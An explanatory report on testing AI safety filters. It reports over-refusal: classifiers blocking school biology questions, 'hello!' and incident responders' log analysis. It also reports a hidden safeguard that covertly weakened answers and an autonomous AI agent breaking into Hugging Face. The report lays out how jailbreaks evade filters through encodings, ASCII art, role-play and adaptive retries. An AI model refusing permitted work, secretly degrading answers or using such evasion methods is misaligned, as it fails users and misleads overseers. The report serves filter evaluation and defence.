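In most rows, the dedicated detectors flagged harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones. They flagged any request in a disguise they detected, whether or not it was harmful, and passed nearly all the others. General models caught at least 80% of the harmful requests in every row except ASCII art, usually with few false positives.

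The results of Prompt Guard 2, a form detector, depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Meta reported a 97.5% detection rate on its private test. In BELLS-O, the larger version caught 93.1% of a public collection of jailbreaks shared online, 68.9% of the role-play attacks and 0% of the encoded requests. Meta drew on public collections for its training data, so the 93.1% figure may not measure performance on unseen attacks. Encoded requests don't have to contain the explicit override that Meta trained the filter to find, so the filter may be working as designed even though it caught none of them.

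General models respond to attack form too. They flagged 43.5% of harmless requests inside code-like markup, perhaps because the markup in this test can include an instruction to ignore safety training. Waibl and colleagues also used a separate set of more than 9,000 prompts that combine disguises. General models flagged these prompts more often when they had more disguises. As the number rose from one to three or more, the median model's detection rate rose slightly, from 85.3% to 88.5%, while its false positive rate rose from 2.8% to 23.2%. All the harmless prompts in that set wrap the same sentence, so the exact rates might differ for another request.

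A more capable model wasn't reliably better at catching attacks. In five of six comparisons between a newer or larger model and its relative, the stronger model flagged fewer harmless requests, but in three of those five it also caught fewer harmful ones. For example, GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% of harmless requests, compared with 15.9% for GPT-5.2, and caught 86.4% of harmful ones, compared with 90.5%.

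The ranking reversed for prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections and flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts, while no general model caught more than 69.2% of injections. The general models were instructed to look for harm, not injections, so a better instruction might narrow the gap.

A filter that judges harm has to work on new kinds of harm as well as new disguises. In a single run, Microsoft's content filter caught 93% of the plain harmful requests about sexual content but only 7% of those about cyberattacks. OpenAI's free moderation filter caught 95% of requests about physical harm and 38% of those about manipulating people. A filter with a fixed list of categories can miss a plain request if the harm isn't on the list or the filter had few examples of it.

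A filter may have an advantage even on newly written prompts if a related model wrote them. In BELLS-O's first run, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of the other filters. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of the prompts. After Waibl and colleagues had another model paraphrase them, the small model's score fell to 94%, while other filters' scores barely changed.

### When the model can read what the filter cannot

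BELLS-O doesn't test guards such as Qwen3Guard on jailbreaks, because their makers built them to judge content. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on jailbreaks, using 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The harmful prompts came from S-Eval, which applies ten attack strategies to harmful requests, and the harmless ones came from real conversations. Of the ten strategies, encoding the request, for example in Base64 or a Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter along the alphabet), reduced the guards' performance the most. The table gives F1 scores.

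| Guard | All prompts | Encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4% | 43.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.0% | 15.2% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1% | 55.0% |

The first column is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because the harmless prompts have no attack form. A guard can therefore score high by detecting attack form, harm or both.

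Many prompts in the second column are probably mislabelled, which is a different problem. Every encoded prompt began as a harmful request, so a filter that flagged all of them should have an F1 score of 100%. But the two sizes of ShieldGemma, which flag far too much in the rest of the test, both score exactly 47.3%, and they also match each other on the reasoning and the replies. A filter that flags everything has an F1 of 2p ÷ (1 + p), where p is the share of prompts labelled harmful. A score of 47.3% from such a filter implies that only about 31% of the encoded prompts had that label. Three language models assigned the labels by majority vote, and they probably failed to decode many of the requests. A filter that decoded one of these requests correctly and flagged it would then be marked wrong.

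This makes the mid-range scores almost meaningless, since flagging everything would match or beat most of them. The lowest scores are still informative. For example, WildGuard's score of zero means it missed even the encoded requests that the labelling models recognised as harmful.

Wei and colleagues warned of this gap, in which the protected model can decode a cipher and the filter cannot. The BELLS-O results for encoded requests show four ways a filter can respond.

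| Filter | Encoded harmful requests flagged | Encoded harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 79.5% | 79.0% |

GPT-5.2 evidently decodes most of the encodings and classifies the request inside. GPT-5 mini decodes some of them, perhaps mainly the easy ones, since the test includes text with a few letters replaced by digits. Prompt Guard 2 doesn't react to the encodings. PIGuard reacts to the encoding regardless of the content. It would stop many attacks in ciphers it cannot decode, but it would also block nearly four in five harmless encoded requests.

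Some capable models also appear to flag requests simply for being encoded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 99.5% of the harmful encoded requests and 91.9% of the harmless ones. Some of those flags may have come from Anthropic's own classifiers rather than the model, because Waibl and colleagues counted a block by the classifiers as a verdict of "harmful".

A request that a filter can't read is dangerous only if the protected model can read it. Nearly all filters fail on ASCII art, and GPT-5.2 catches just 11.6% of harmful requests written that way. But BELLS-O doesn't test whether any model would understand and answer those requests, so the practical danger is unknown. Waibl and colleagues also set the general models to reason as little as possible, to save time and money. Even if the same model is used as both filter and assistant, it may decode a request as an assistant that it missed as a filter,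 if it reasons for longer.

A builder can check, without any jailbreaks, for encodings that the protected model can decode but the filter can't classify. The builder can take 50 harmful and 50 harmless plain-text requests that the filter classifies correctly, write each in a dozen encodings, and check whether the filter still separates the two groups in each encoding. The builder can then ask the protected model to decode harmless sentences in the same encodings. The builder needs another defence for any encoding that the model can decode but in which the filter no longer separates the two groups.

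Ordinary software can decode a common encoding such as Base64 before the text reaches the filter. No ready-made decoder exists for a cipher that the attacker explains in the prompt, so the builder may have to flag the encoding itself. Checking the reply helps only if the reply is in plain language. In *TRACE*, YuFeng-XGuard's F1 on replies fell from 86.1% to 35.2% when the request was encoded, although doubtful labels may affect that figure too.

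### Training without any jailbreaks

A filter that reads the protected model's activations might avoid part of this gap, because it can use whatever information the model has extracted from the request. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alert*, built such a filter and gave it an unusually strict test of transfer. They trained it on plain harmful and harmless requests but no jailbreaks, so every attack in the test was new to it.

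The detector works in four steps:

1. It runs the request through the first four layers of the model.
2. It takes two sets of numbers that the fourth layer would normally multiply together. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, each set separated harmful from harmless requests better than the layer's final output did.
3. It averages each set over all the tokens, giving less weight to tokens that are unlike those in ordinary prompts. The weight falls exponentially with distance, so a token at distance 3 from the typical value counts about a seventh as much as one at distance 1. This reduces the influence of a strange template.
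4. A small classifier scores each set, and the detector averages the two scores.

Lin and colleagues tested the detector on three small open models from 2023 and 2024, using three attacks and three sets of harmful requests. Its average accuracy was 96.3% on Llama 3, 94.4% on Mistral and 90.0% on Vicuna. Several earlier detectors did little better than guessing when they also had to work without examples of jailbreaks. The next best detector averaged 75.8% on Llama 3.

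The second step, switching from the fourth layer's ordinary output to the two intermediate sets, made the largest difference. Against AutoDAN, an attack that searches for readable jailbreak text, it raised the classifier's accuracy from 49.0% to 93.8%. Weighting the tokens raised accuracy further, to 97.6%.

These results show that a filter trained only on plain requests can catch some unfamiliar attacks, but not that it recognised the harm in them. All the harmless test requests were plain, so a classifier that labelled anything unusual as harmful would have done just as well. One of the attacks, CodeChameleon, encrypts the request and puts it into a programming task. It seems unlikely that a model has decrypted anything by its fourth layer, yet the detector caught these requests about as easily as the others. Testing it on harmless requests in the same wrapper would show whether it was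 detecting the harm or only the unusual form.

Lin and colleagues made the plain requests hard to tell apart by having GPT-5 write a harmless partner for each harmful request, with the same sentence structure and tone, so the classifier couldn't succeed by learning typical phrasings. But the false positive rate was high. On one collection, the detector's accuracy of 94.5% and F1 of 94.8% are consistent with it catching all 64 jailbreaks and flagging 7 of 64 harmless requests, or 11%. Ordinary traffic contains fewer harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, so the rate in use would probably be lower.

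One of the three test attacks, AutoDAN, was also not new to the researchers, who had chosen the fourth layer after comparing how the model processed harmless, harmful and AutoDAN prompts. The results on the other two attacks are therefore better evidence of transfer.

Luo and colleagues' score, which predicts whether a jailbreak will work on a particular model, also kept most of its accuracy on wrappers it had not been trained on. Evidently, predictors that use a model's internal signals can still work on new attacks, with some loss of accuracy, whether they are trained on harm or on the model's response.

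### Why one study found most attacks detectable

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, reached the more hopeful conclusion that nearly every jailbreak technique they tried could be detected by at least one filter. This suggests that research on unprotected models has exaggerated the danger of these attacks. They ran ten published attacks on seven models, using 417 harmful requests and a harmless counterpart for each. A harmful request counted as passing only if the filter missed both the request and the reply.

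The study's main finding is about the best filter for each attack, but the results for a single filter are much less reassuring. The table shows, for two of the attacks, the share of attempts on Mistral 7B that passed both checks. In the PAIR attack, another model rewrites the request.

| Filter | PAIR | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's first Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard | 9% | 20% |
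| OpenAI's moderation filter | 18% | 64% |
| InjecGuard | 53% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 8% | 100% |

GradSafe, which looks for patterns in how the model's parameters would change, stopped most of the PAIR attempts but none of the CodeChameleon ones. InjecGuard, a prompt injection detector, stopped the encrypted CodeChameleon requests but let through half of PAIR's. A company has to choose its filters before it knows which attacks it will face. It could run all five filters together, but their false positives would add up. If each wrongly flagged a different 1% of harmless requests, together they would flag 5%.

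Prompt Guard's detection rate is near 100% in this study, but the same product caught only 54.5% of jailbreaks in BELLS. The attacks differ, and BELLS includes encodings such as Base64. The two teams may also have treated Prompt Guard's verdicts differently, since its first version had separate labels for jailbreaks and for embedded instructions. A filter can also reach a detection rate near 100% by flagging every unusual prompt, and this study doesn't test for that because its harmless counterparts were ordinary requests without a wrapper.

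The most important difference in design is the attacker's aim. The attacks in the study try to overcome the model's refusals, not to get past a filter. Long templates, encryption and strange suffixes have no downside for an attacker when the model's refusals are the only defense, but they give a filter plenty to detect. Xin and colleagues found that some more advanced attacks evaded detection but produced harmful answers less often. This supports using a filter and a model's refusals together. It is weaker evidence about how well they would stop an attacker who knows about the filter and keeps adjusting the request until it gets past both.

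### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

All these benchmarks use fixed sets of prompts. The tester writes the attacks, runs each filter on them once and reports the share caught. This is a fair way to compare filters, but a determined attacker can try again after each failure and needs only one version of the attack to work.

If a filter catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 gets past the filter is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. With a detection rate of 99% it is 39%, and with 99.9% it is 5%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance may be lower, because fifty small variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason, or higher, because the attacker can learn from each block. An attempt that passes the filter must still get a useful answer from the model, and a company can close the account of someone who triggers the filter repeatedly.

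The attacker can also choose the technique, so a filter's average detection rate across techniques matters less than its rate on the technique it catches least often. The average depends on how many prompts of each kind the tester included, and an attacker need not use the same mix. GPT-5.2 caught 84.4% of harmful requests in BELLS-O's own jailbreak set. Without ASCII art, the figure would be about 94%, but an attacker who knew the results would pick ASCII art if the protected model could read it.

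Mariaccia and colleagues cite a leaderboard built with BET, an automated tool for adaptive attacks, on which every tested model eventually gave a harmful response for every behaviour tested. Most behaviours took fewer than 50 steps. This search would work in much the same way against a filter if the attacker could see the filter's verdicts.

The benchmarks also contain few requests rewritten by another model, the most adaptable class of attack. BELLS has 60 such harmful prompts, and BELLS-O has none. The nonsense suffixes in BELLS-O also only imitate machine-optimised ones. Rewriting caused trouble for several filters in earlier experiments, including Llama Guard and the probes built for Gemini. The detection rates of around 90% for general models in BELLS-O therefore come from a test that omits one of the hardest kinds of attack.

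Attackers can adapt to a form detector more easily than to a consequence predictor, because they can change the wrapper and keep the same request. An attacker could escape an ideal consequence predictor only by asking for something less harmful. Real predictors are easier to escape, since an attacker can make the harm harder to recognize or spread it over several messages. One commenter on the BELLS post still defended detecting jailbreaks, either against unsophisticated attackers or where the company checks conversations afterwards and responds quickly, provided the model itself refuses harmful requests that are stated plainly.

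To test a filter against attackers who adapt, its builder has to let testers work much as an attacker would. The tester, who can be a person or another model, submits a request, learns whether the filter blocked it, changes it and tries again. Anthropic has had people attack its constitutional classifiers this way for thousands of hours. The builder records how many attempts each success took and whether the reply would have been useful to an attacker, since a disguise that gets a request past the filter may also keep the model from understanding it. After retraining the filter on the successes, the builder needs a fresh round of attempts, because the old ones are now a fixed test set and don't adapt to the retrained filter.

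## Testing a filter on harmless role-play and other innocent requests

A filter can have a low overall false positive rate and still block much of what one group of people asks. Suppose 2% of harmless requests are role-play, and a filter flags half of those but only 0.1% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate is 2% × 50% + 98% × 0.1%, or about 1.1%, but people who role-play with the model have half of their requests blocked. A builder therefore needs to test the filter on several sets of harmless requests, each chosen to trigger false positives in a different way, and measure the false positive rate on each set separately.

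Form detectors tend to flag personas, fictional frames and words that are common in attacks. Filters meant to predict consequences tend to flag alarming topics, and therefore requests from people who work on those topics, such as virologists and security engineers.

### Trigger words

Filters made this kind of mistake long before language models. In 1996, residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, could not sign up for the internet service AOL because a profanity filter matched four letters in the town's name (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*).

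Trained classifiers can do much the same with whole words. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, measured this with NotInject, a collection of 339 harmless sentences full of words that are common in prompt injections. They built it in three steps:

1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, and looked for words with a much higher rank among the attacks. For example, a word that came 40th in the attacks and 3,000th in the ordinary requests would have a rank difference of 2,960.
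2. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words that had little to do with attacks.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 sentences with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three. People then checked that all of them were harmless.

In a typical case, a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning. When Li and Liu examined a leading open detector on a question like this, it gave extremely high weight to the word "ignore" and classified the question as an attack.

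All four open detectors in the test, including Meta's first Prompt Guard, scored below 60%. Every sentence is harmless, so each detector wrongly flagged more than 40% of them, which is not much better than chance. Llama Guard 3 and the commercial Lakera Guard passed far more of the sentences but were worse at catching real injections. This is unsurprising for Llama Guard 3, because it is designed to detect harmful content and many injections contain none.

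Li and Liu also built a filter, InjecGuard, and checked it for shortcuts. After training the classifier in the ordinary way, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged had to be a shortcut. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences from random combinations of the flagged tokens and added these sentences to the training data. The resulting filter averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary requests and NotInject, similar to GPT-4o.

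A later result suggests that this repair only fixed the detector's reaction to single words. InjecGuard, now called PIGuard, did well on injections in BELLS-O but flagged more than half of the harmless requests in jailbreak disguises, apparently because it still reacted to the disguises.

NotInject's rates are also not estimates for ordinary traffic, where few sentences contain three trigger words. The collection is useful for finding a weakness and checking whether a fix has worked.

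### Alarming questions and harmless jailbreaks

The harmless prompts in NotInject contain words common in attacks, while those in XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, contain words associated with harm. XSTest has 250 safe questions in ten groups of 25. One group uses words with two meanings, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. Others use figurative language or ask about violence in a video game or historical events. XSTest also has 200 unsafe questions with similar wording, so a filter that flags nothing can't get a perfect score.

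The groups help show which kinds of wording trigger false positives, but they are small. If a filter flags 2 of the 25 questions in a group, its measured false positive rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 26%. A builder who sees a problem in one group should write another hundred questions of that kind before concluding much.

WildJailbreak, a dataset that Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2024, includes harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak tactics. The researchers collected the tactics from real conversations with chatbots, then had language models apply them to both harmful and harmless requests. The test set has 2,000 harmful prompts of this kind and 210 harmless ones. A filter that flagged all 2,210 would be right 90% of the time, so a single accuracy figure is close to useless. Anyone testing a filter on this set has to report the detection rate and the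 false positive rate separately.

XSTest and WildJailbreak work best together. A filter that detects attack form should pass nearly all of XSTest's safe questions but flag many of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. A filter that reacts to alarming words should have more trouble with XSTest. Neither collection is hard enough to rule out that a filter is reacting to stated purposes, which CB-Bench tests with alarming backgrounds.

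Filters from 2025 and 2026 still wrongly flag harmless requests written in the form of an attack. In BELLS-O, the median jailbreak detector flagged most harmless requests that used role-play, fiction or appeals to authority, and the median general model flagged about one in six of them.

### Role-play and fiction

Those wrappers imitate jailbreaks, which are short and push the model towards a single answer. Someone who talks to a companion character every evening instead keeps the same persona for weeks, sends hundreds of short messages, and moves between everyday scenes and sword fights. To test a filter for a companion service, a builder needs whole conversations, either from users who have agreed to share them or from paid writers.

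The builder should count interrupted conversations as well as flagged messages. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of messages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in a 200-message conversation is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice the errors will cluster. For example, if the filter processes the character description with every message and the description triggers it, one user will be flagged constantly while another never is.

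Fiction about crime is harder, because some of it should be blocked. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a retired burglar tells his granddaughter how he once robbed a jeweller's shop. In one version, he talks about the rain, his nerves, and the brother who knew about alarms. In the second, he also gives complete, working instructions for disabling a common type of alarm.

The fictional frame changes the form of both versions but not their consequences. The burglar's account in the first would still help nobody rob a shop if it were summarized plainly, and the second would be just as helpful if it were rewritten as a list of steps. This suggests judging a story by whether the information in it would be acceptable if written plainly on its own.

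A builder can run this test with four texts per scene. The table shows the expected verdicts from a form detector that treats fiction as a sign of attack, a filter that flags the topic of burglary, and a consequence predictor.

| Text | Form detector | Topic filter | Consequence predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene without working instructions | Flags | Flags | Passes |
| Scene with working instructions | Flags | Flags | Flags |
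| Plain summary of the robbery | Passes | Flags | Passes |
| Plain list of working instructions | Passes | Flags | Flags |

With 50 scenes, the results might look like this: the filter flags 60% of scenes without instructions, 90% of scenes with them, 5% of the plain summaries and 85% of the plain instructions. Fiction then adds 55 percentage points to the flags on harmless text and only 5 to the flags on harmful text. This filter recognises the instructions fairly well, but it treats a story about crime as almost sufficient evidence of harm. (These numbers are invented.)

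A builder would rather not write 50 sets of working criminal instructions to test a guard. If the guard reads a written policy, the builder can instead give it one that forbids complete pancake recipes and test it on stories about cooks, some of whom give the full recipe while others only reminisce about breakfast. This measures whether the guard can distinguish stories that contain forbidden content from stories that don't, but not whether it can judge real criminal instructions that require technical knowledge, for example of alarms.

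The test also works best on the reply. A request for "a scene where a burglar explains how he did it" could produce a harmless or a harmful version, so a filter placed before the model has to block both or pass both. An exchange classifier reads the request and the reply together, so it can base its decision on what the burglar actually says.

Somebody has to judge whether the instructions in a role-play would work, and this takes expertise that the filter may lack. Thriller writers are good at technical dialogue that sounds right but is nonsense. A filter with no knowledge of alarms will probably flag both nonsense and working instructions about them, because both contain part names, numbers and a sequence of steps. Missing a harmful message is more dangerous, and this can happen when a single vague remark gives a skilled reader the one thing they lacked but looks harmless to everyone else.

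A builder can at least test how well the filter distinguishes working instructions from broken ones. An expert takes the scenes with working instructions and changes a detail in each so that the instructions fail, keeping the tone and length the same. If the filter flags the broken versions as often as the working ones, it is responding to technical-looking prose. The builder may decide to accept that for the most dangerous subjects, where blocking some nonsense does little harm, but should know that the filter will also block novelists' harmless scenes.

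### Claude Fable 5's launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that sent flagged requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Complaints began within hours. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch on June 10, but no longer did by the time the article appeared. The question has no attack form and its answer is in school textbooks, so of the three signals, only topic can explain the switch.

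Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, collected more complaints for The Register, a news site. Immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that the classifier flagged the word "cancer". Another user could not get help editing the résumé of an application security architect. The topic again seems the likely cause, suggested by the job title in the second case, but a bug report doesn't always include everything the classifier read.

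Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation, found that Fable 5 switched models at the start of nearly every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". According to Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), Famulare concluded that the classifier was scoring the text that the tool sends automatically with every request. This text included the names of data sources he had connected, one of which referred to the global burden of disease. If he is right, the classifier reacted to the topic of a data source's name. Renaming the data sources and sending "hello!" again would test this.

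The most systematic outside evidence is *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test with 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an old collection of exam questions. The tester sent each question separately and asked for only the letter of the right answer.

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
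| School biology | 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Virology | 11 |
| Computer security | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. The same tool sent every question, and all the mathematics questions got through, so the automatic text cannot explain these blocks by itself. The consequences of answering cannot explain them either, because the questions asked only for a single letter.

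The headline figure of 36% includes virology and computer security, which the tester chose as subjects the classifier was supposed to flag. Leaving them out barely changes the figure, to 32 of 90 (35.6%). The classifier blocked all 15 school biology questions and 11 of the 15 virology questions. With so few questions, that difference could be chance, so it is safer to say that the classifier didn't distinguish between the two subjects than to say, as the test does, that it blocked school biology more heavily.

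Computer security is the exception, possibly because the classifier flagged requests to do something, such as write an attack, and these questions only tested knowledge. That would be closer to judging consequence. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that another tester, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, so the exception may not hold much beyond this test.

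The same article shows how much the false positives affected the scores. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each block counted as a failure. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. Testers also had to search Claude Code's logs to find out which model had answered, because the answers didn't show the switch.

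Anthropic had warned that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests, and said they would flag under 5% of sessions on average. That average is compatible with all the complaints. If 4% of sessions concerned biology, and the classifiers flagged all of these plus 0.5% of other sessions, the average would be about 4.5%, but biologists still couldn't use the model for their work. The figure also includes correct flags, so it is not a false positive rate.

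According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because narrowing the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The classifier had therefore learned to detect a topic, roughly as Anthropic intended. Anthropic's reason for this was that consequences are hard to judge. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and a capable attacker can pass off harmful work as vaccine work.

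In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that guide the classifier's training data, adding detailed exceptions for benign uses, and retrained it. In Anthropic's own tests, switches to the older model on biology requests fell by about 85%, though that figure counts all switches, including justified ones. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model. The classifier now targets the more dangerous branches of biology rather than the whole field, which predicts harm better but still relies partly on topic.

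Cybersecurity seems to have improved less. After the model's return to service, it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reported complaints that the filters were blocking many ordinary programming tasks. Anthropic tells users on its help page to expect high rates of switching on cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is also the only main category missing from the page's list of the three categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026.

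Anthropic had treated requests about building advanced AI models differently. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model would give these requests a weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protest, the company apologised and made the intervention visible. People outside the company can't measure the false positives of a hidden safeguard, because a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary poor one. But in a statement that Hyrax quotes, Anthropic argued that a hidden safeguard is harder to work around and can therefore be targeted much more narrowly. By that argument, making it visible means blocking more innocent requests, and Anthropic did warn of more false positives.

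A developer who can see that a request was blocked may still not know what triggered the block. When Fable 5 refuses a request through Anthropic's API, Anthropic returns the policy area, such as cybersecurity, and a short explanation. This identifies the classifier that fired, but to learn which words set it off, the developer has to change the request and send it again.

### Investigators locked out during an attack

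In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When the company's investigators tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, safeguards blocked them. The first-hand account of the incident comes from Hugging Face. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an essay published in August for Cisco's security research arm, Cisco Talos, used the case to warn other security teams.

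Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events left by an attacker. The security team wanted to use language models to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It first sent the log to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face concluded that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines and finished in hours work that usually takes days.

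Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused. Fortune (2026) reports only that one came from a leading American company. *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, names Claude Opus and Fable. It is also unclear whether a separate filter blocked the requests or the models refused them.

It is unclear which signal caused the block. Nobody was attempting a jailbreak, and the malicious code in the log was an attack on computers, whereas attack form here means a trick played on a model. A form detector could still have reacted if the log contained instructions that the attacker's software had given to its own AI agents, but Hugging Face doesn't mention any. The simplest explanation is that the filter reacted to the topic. It may also have reacted to the possible consequences, since a clear explanation of how an exploit works could help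 the next attacker as well as the victim.

Bianco calls the time that defenders lose in this way the "safety penalty", and points out that attackers can avoid it by choosing a model that never refuses. This is partly an argument about uplift, since blocking a commercial model from analysing the log protects very little if a freely available model can do the same analysis. The argument is weaker for tasks that only the strongest commercial models can do, though Bianco thinks that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Hugging Face was more cautious, and wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

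Bianco advises teams to measure, before an emergency, how often a model refuses legitimate work. *Choose your fighter* (Bianco, 2026), his test of models for security teams, shows one way to include refusals in the result. Talos gave simulated logs to 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings. Each round needed valid reports from four AI reviewers, with a limited number of retries after a refusal. Talos then divided the cost of all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of complete rounds. Small refusal rates add up under this rule, since a 5% chance of each reviewer being blocked would leave 19% of rounds incomplete if there were no retries. *Sorry, I can’t help with that* (Bianco, 2026) adds that higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked responses, so a team should measure refusals at the setting it plans to use.

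A filter's builder can also test which signal causes such blocks. The builder makes a copy of an old attack log, replacing the malicious commands in the copy with harmless ones. The builder then submits each version to the filter twice, once with a request for a timeline of events and once with a request for a working copy of the attack. If the filter blocks the real log with both requests, it is reacting to the log's contents. A consequence predictor should pass both timeline requests and flag only the request to rebuild the real attack.

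## Deciding when the user's intent is uncertain

A filter can predict exactly what an answer would enable without being able to determine whether it will do harm. Someone who asks how to open a common house lock without the key may be locked out of their own home or trying to break into someone else's. The same answer would help in both cases, and the text of the request doesn't show which one applies. Whoever sets the filter has to decide how much risk of helping a burglar is worth taking to help people who are locked out.

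### A rule for blocking

Let p be the probability that a person who sends a given request means harm. Let H be the expected harm from answering a malicious person, and let b be the benefit of the answer to an innocent one. H counts only the harm that the answer adds, so it already accounts for uplift.

Blocking the request brings neither the benefit nor the harm. Answering it brings an expected benefit of (1 − p) × b and an expected harm of p × H. The filter should block when the harm is larger:

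p × H > (1 − p) × b

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × H gives the rule:

p ÷ (1 − p) > b ÷ H

The left side is the odds that the user means harm. Attack form changes these odds because jailbreaks are more common among people who mean harm. The consequence determines H, and therefore how high the odds must be before blocking is worthwhile.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people who send a certain request mean harm, and that a jailbreak template is ten times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. When the filter detects the template, it should multiply the odds that the sender means harm by ten, which raises p to about 1 in 1,000. The table, whose numbers are also assumed, shows the right decision for three values of H.

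| H | Block if the odds exceed | No template (p = 1 in 10,000) | Template (p = about 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × b | 1 to 10 | Answer | Answer |
| 5,000 × b | 1 to 5,000 | Answer | Block |
| 100,000 × b | 1 to 100,000 | Block | Block |

The template changes the decision only when H is between about 1,000 and 10,000 times b. Below that range the filter should answer even if it sees a template, and above it the filter should block even if it doesn't. A pancake recipe is the extreme case. H is zero, so the filter should pass the recipe in any disguise, even if nearly everyone who uses that disguise is a criminal. (The table ignores the small drop in p when a template is absent, which is reasonable if most harmful requests have no template either.)

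A filter that follows this rule will often be wrong about individual people. In the middle row, about 999 of every 1,000 users it blocks for using a template are innocent. Blocking them is still right under the rule, because the one harmful user would do more damage than blocking does to the other 999.

The rule also applies when a blocked request goes to a weaker model. b and H are then the differences between the two models' answers. If the weaker model gives innocent users 90% of the benefit but harmful users only half the help, b falls to a tenth of its former value and H to a half. The filter should then block at about a fifth of the previous odds.

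### Weak points of the rule

Nobody knows p, because a company's count of banned accounts leaves out the harmful users it misses, and most people who send a suspicious request never reveal what they did with the answer. An error in the starting estimate of p moves every threshold by the same factor. If 1 in 1,000 people who send the request mean harm, the template changes the decision only when H is between about 100 and 1,000 times b. If 1 in 100,000 do, the range is about 10,000 to 100,000 times b. If H is 5,000 times b, the filter should block everyone under the high estimate, nobody under the low one, and only users of the template under the original one. All three estimates lead to the same decision only when H is very small or very large relative to b. For example, the filter should answer when H is 10 times b and block when it is a million times b.

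Attackers also adapt to the filter, using the template less once it counts against them. Suppose 30% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones initially use the template, which gives the ratio of ten. If the harmful share falls to 3%, the template no longer helps distinguish the two, but a filter that still multiplies the odds by ten will keep blocking novelists and hobbyists. The builder therefore has to keep re-estimating the ratio from recent requests. Driving attackers away from the template still has some value, since they presumably used it to get past the model's own refusals.

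Users can change a stated purpose as easily as a template, and those who hide their real purpose may be the most dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, argues that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user. Skilled users ask questions that look beneficial. H therefore differs between harmful users, and the rule has to add up the expected harm from each kind. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people who send a request are clumsy criminals, for whom H is 1,000b, and 1 in 100,000 are skilled ones, for whom H is 100,000b. The clumsy criminals add an expected harm of 0.1b per request and the skilled ones add b, so most of the reason for blocking comes from the users the filter is least likely to recognise.

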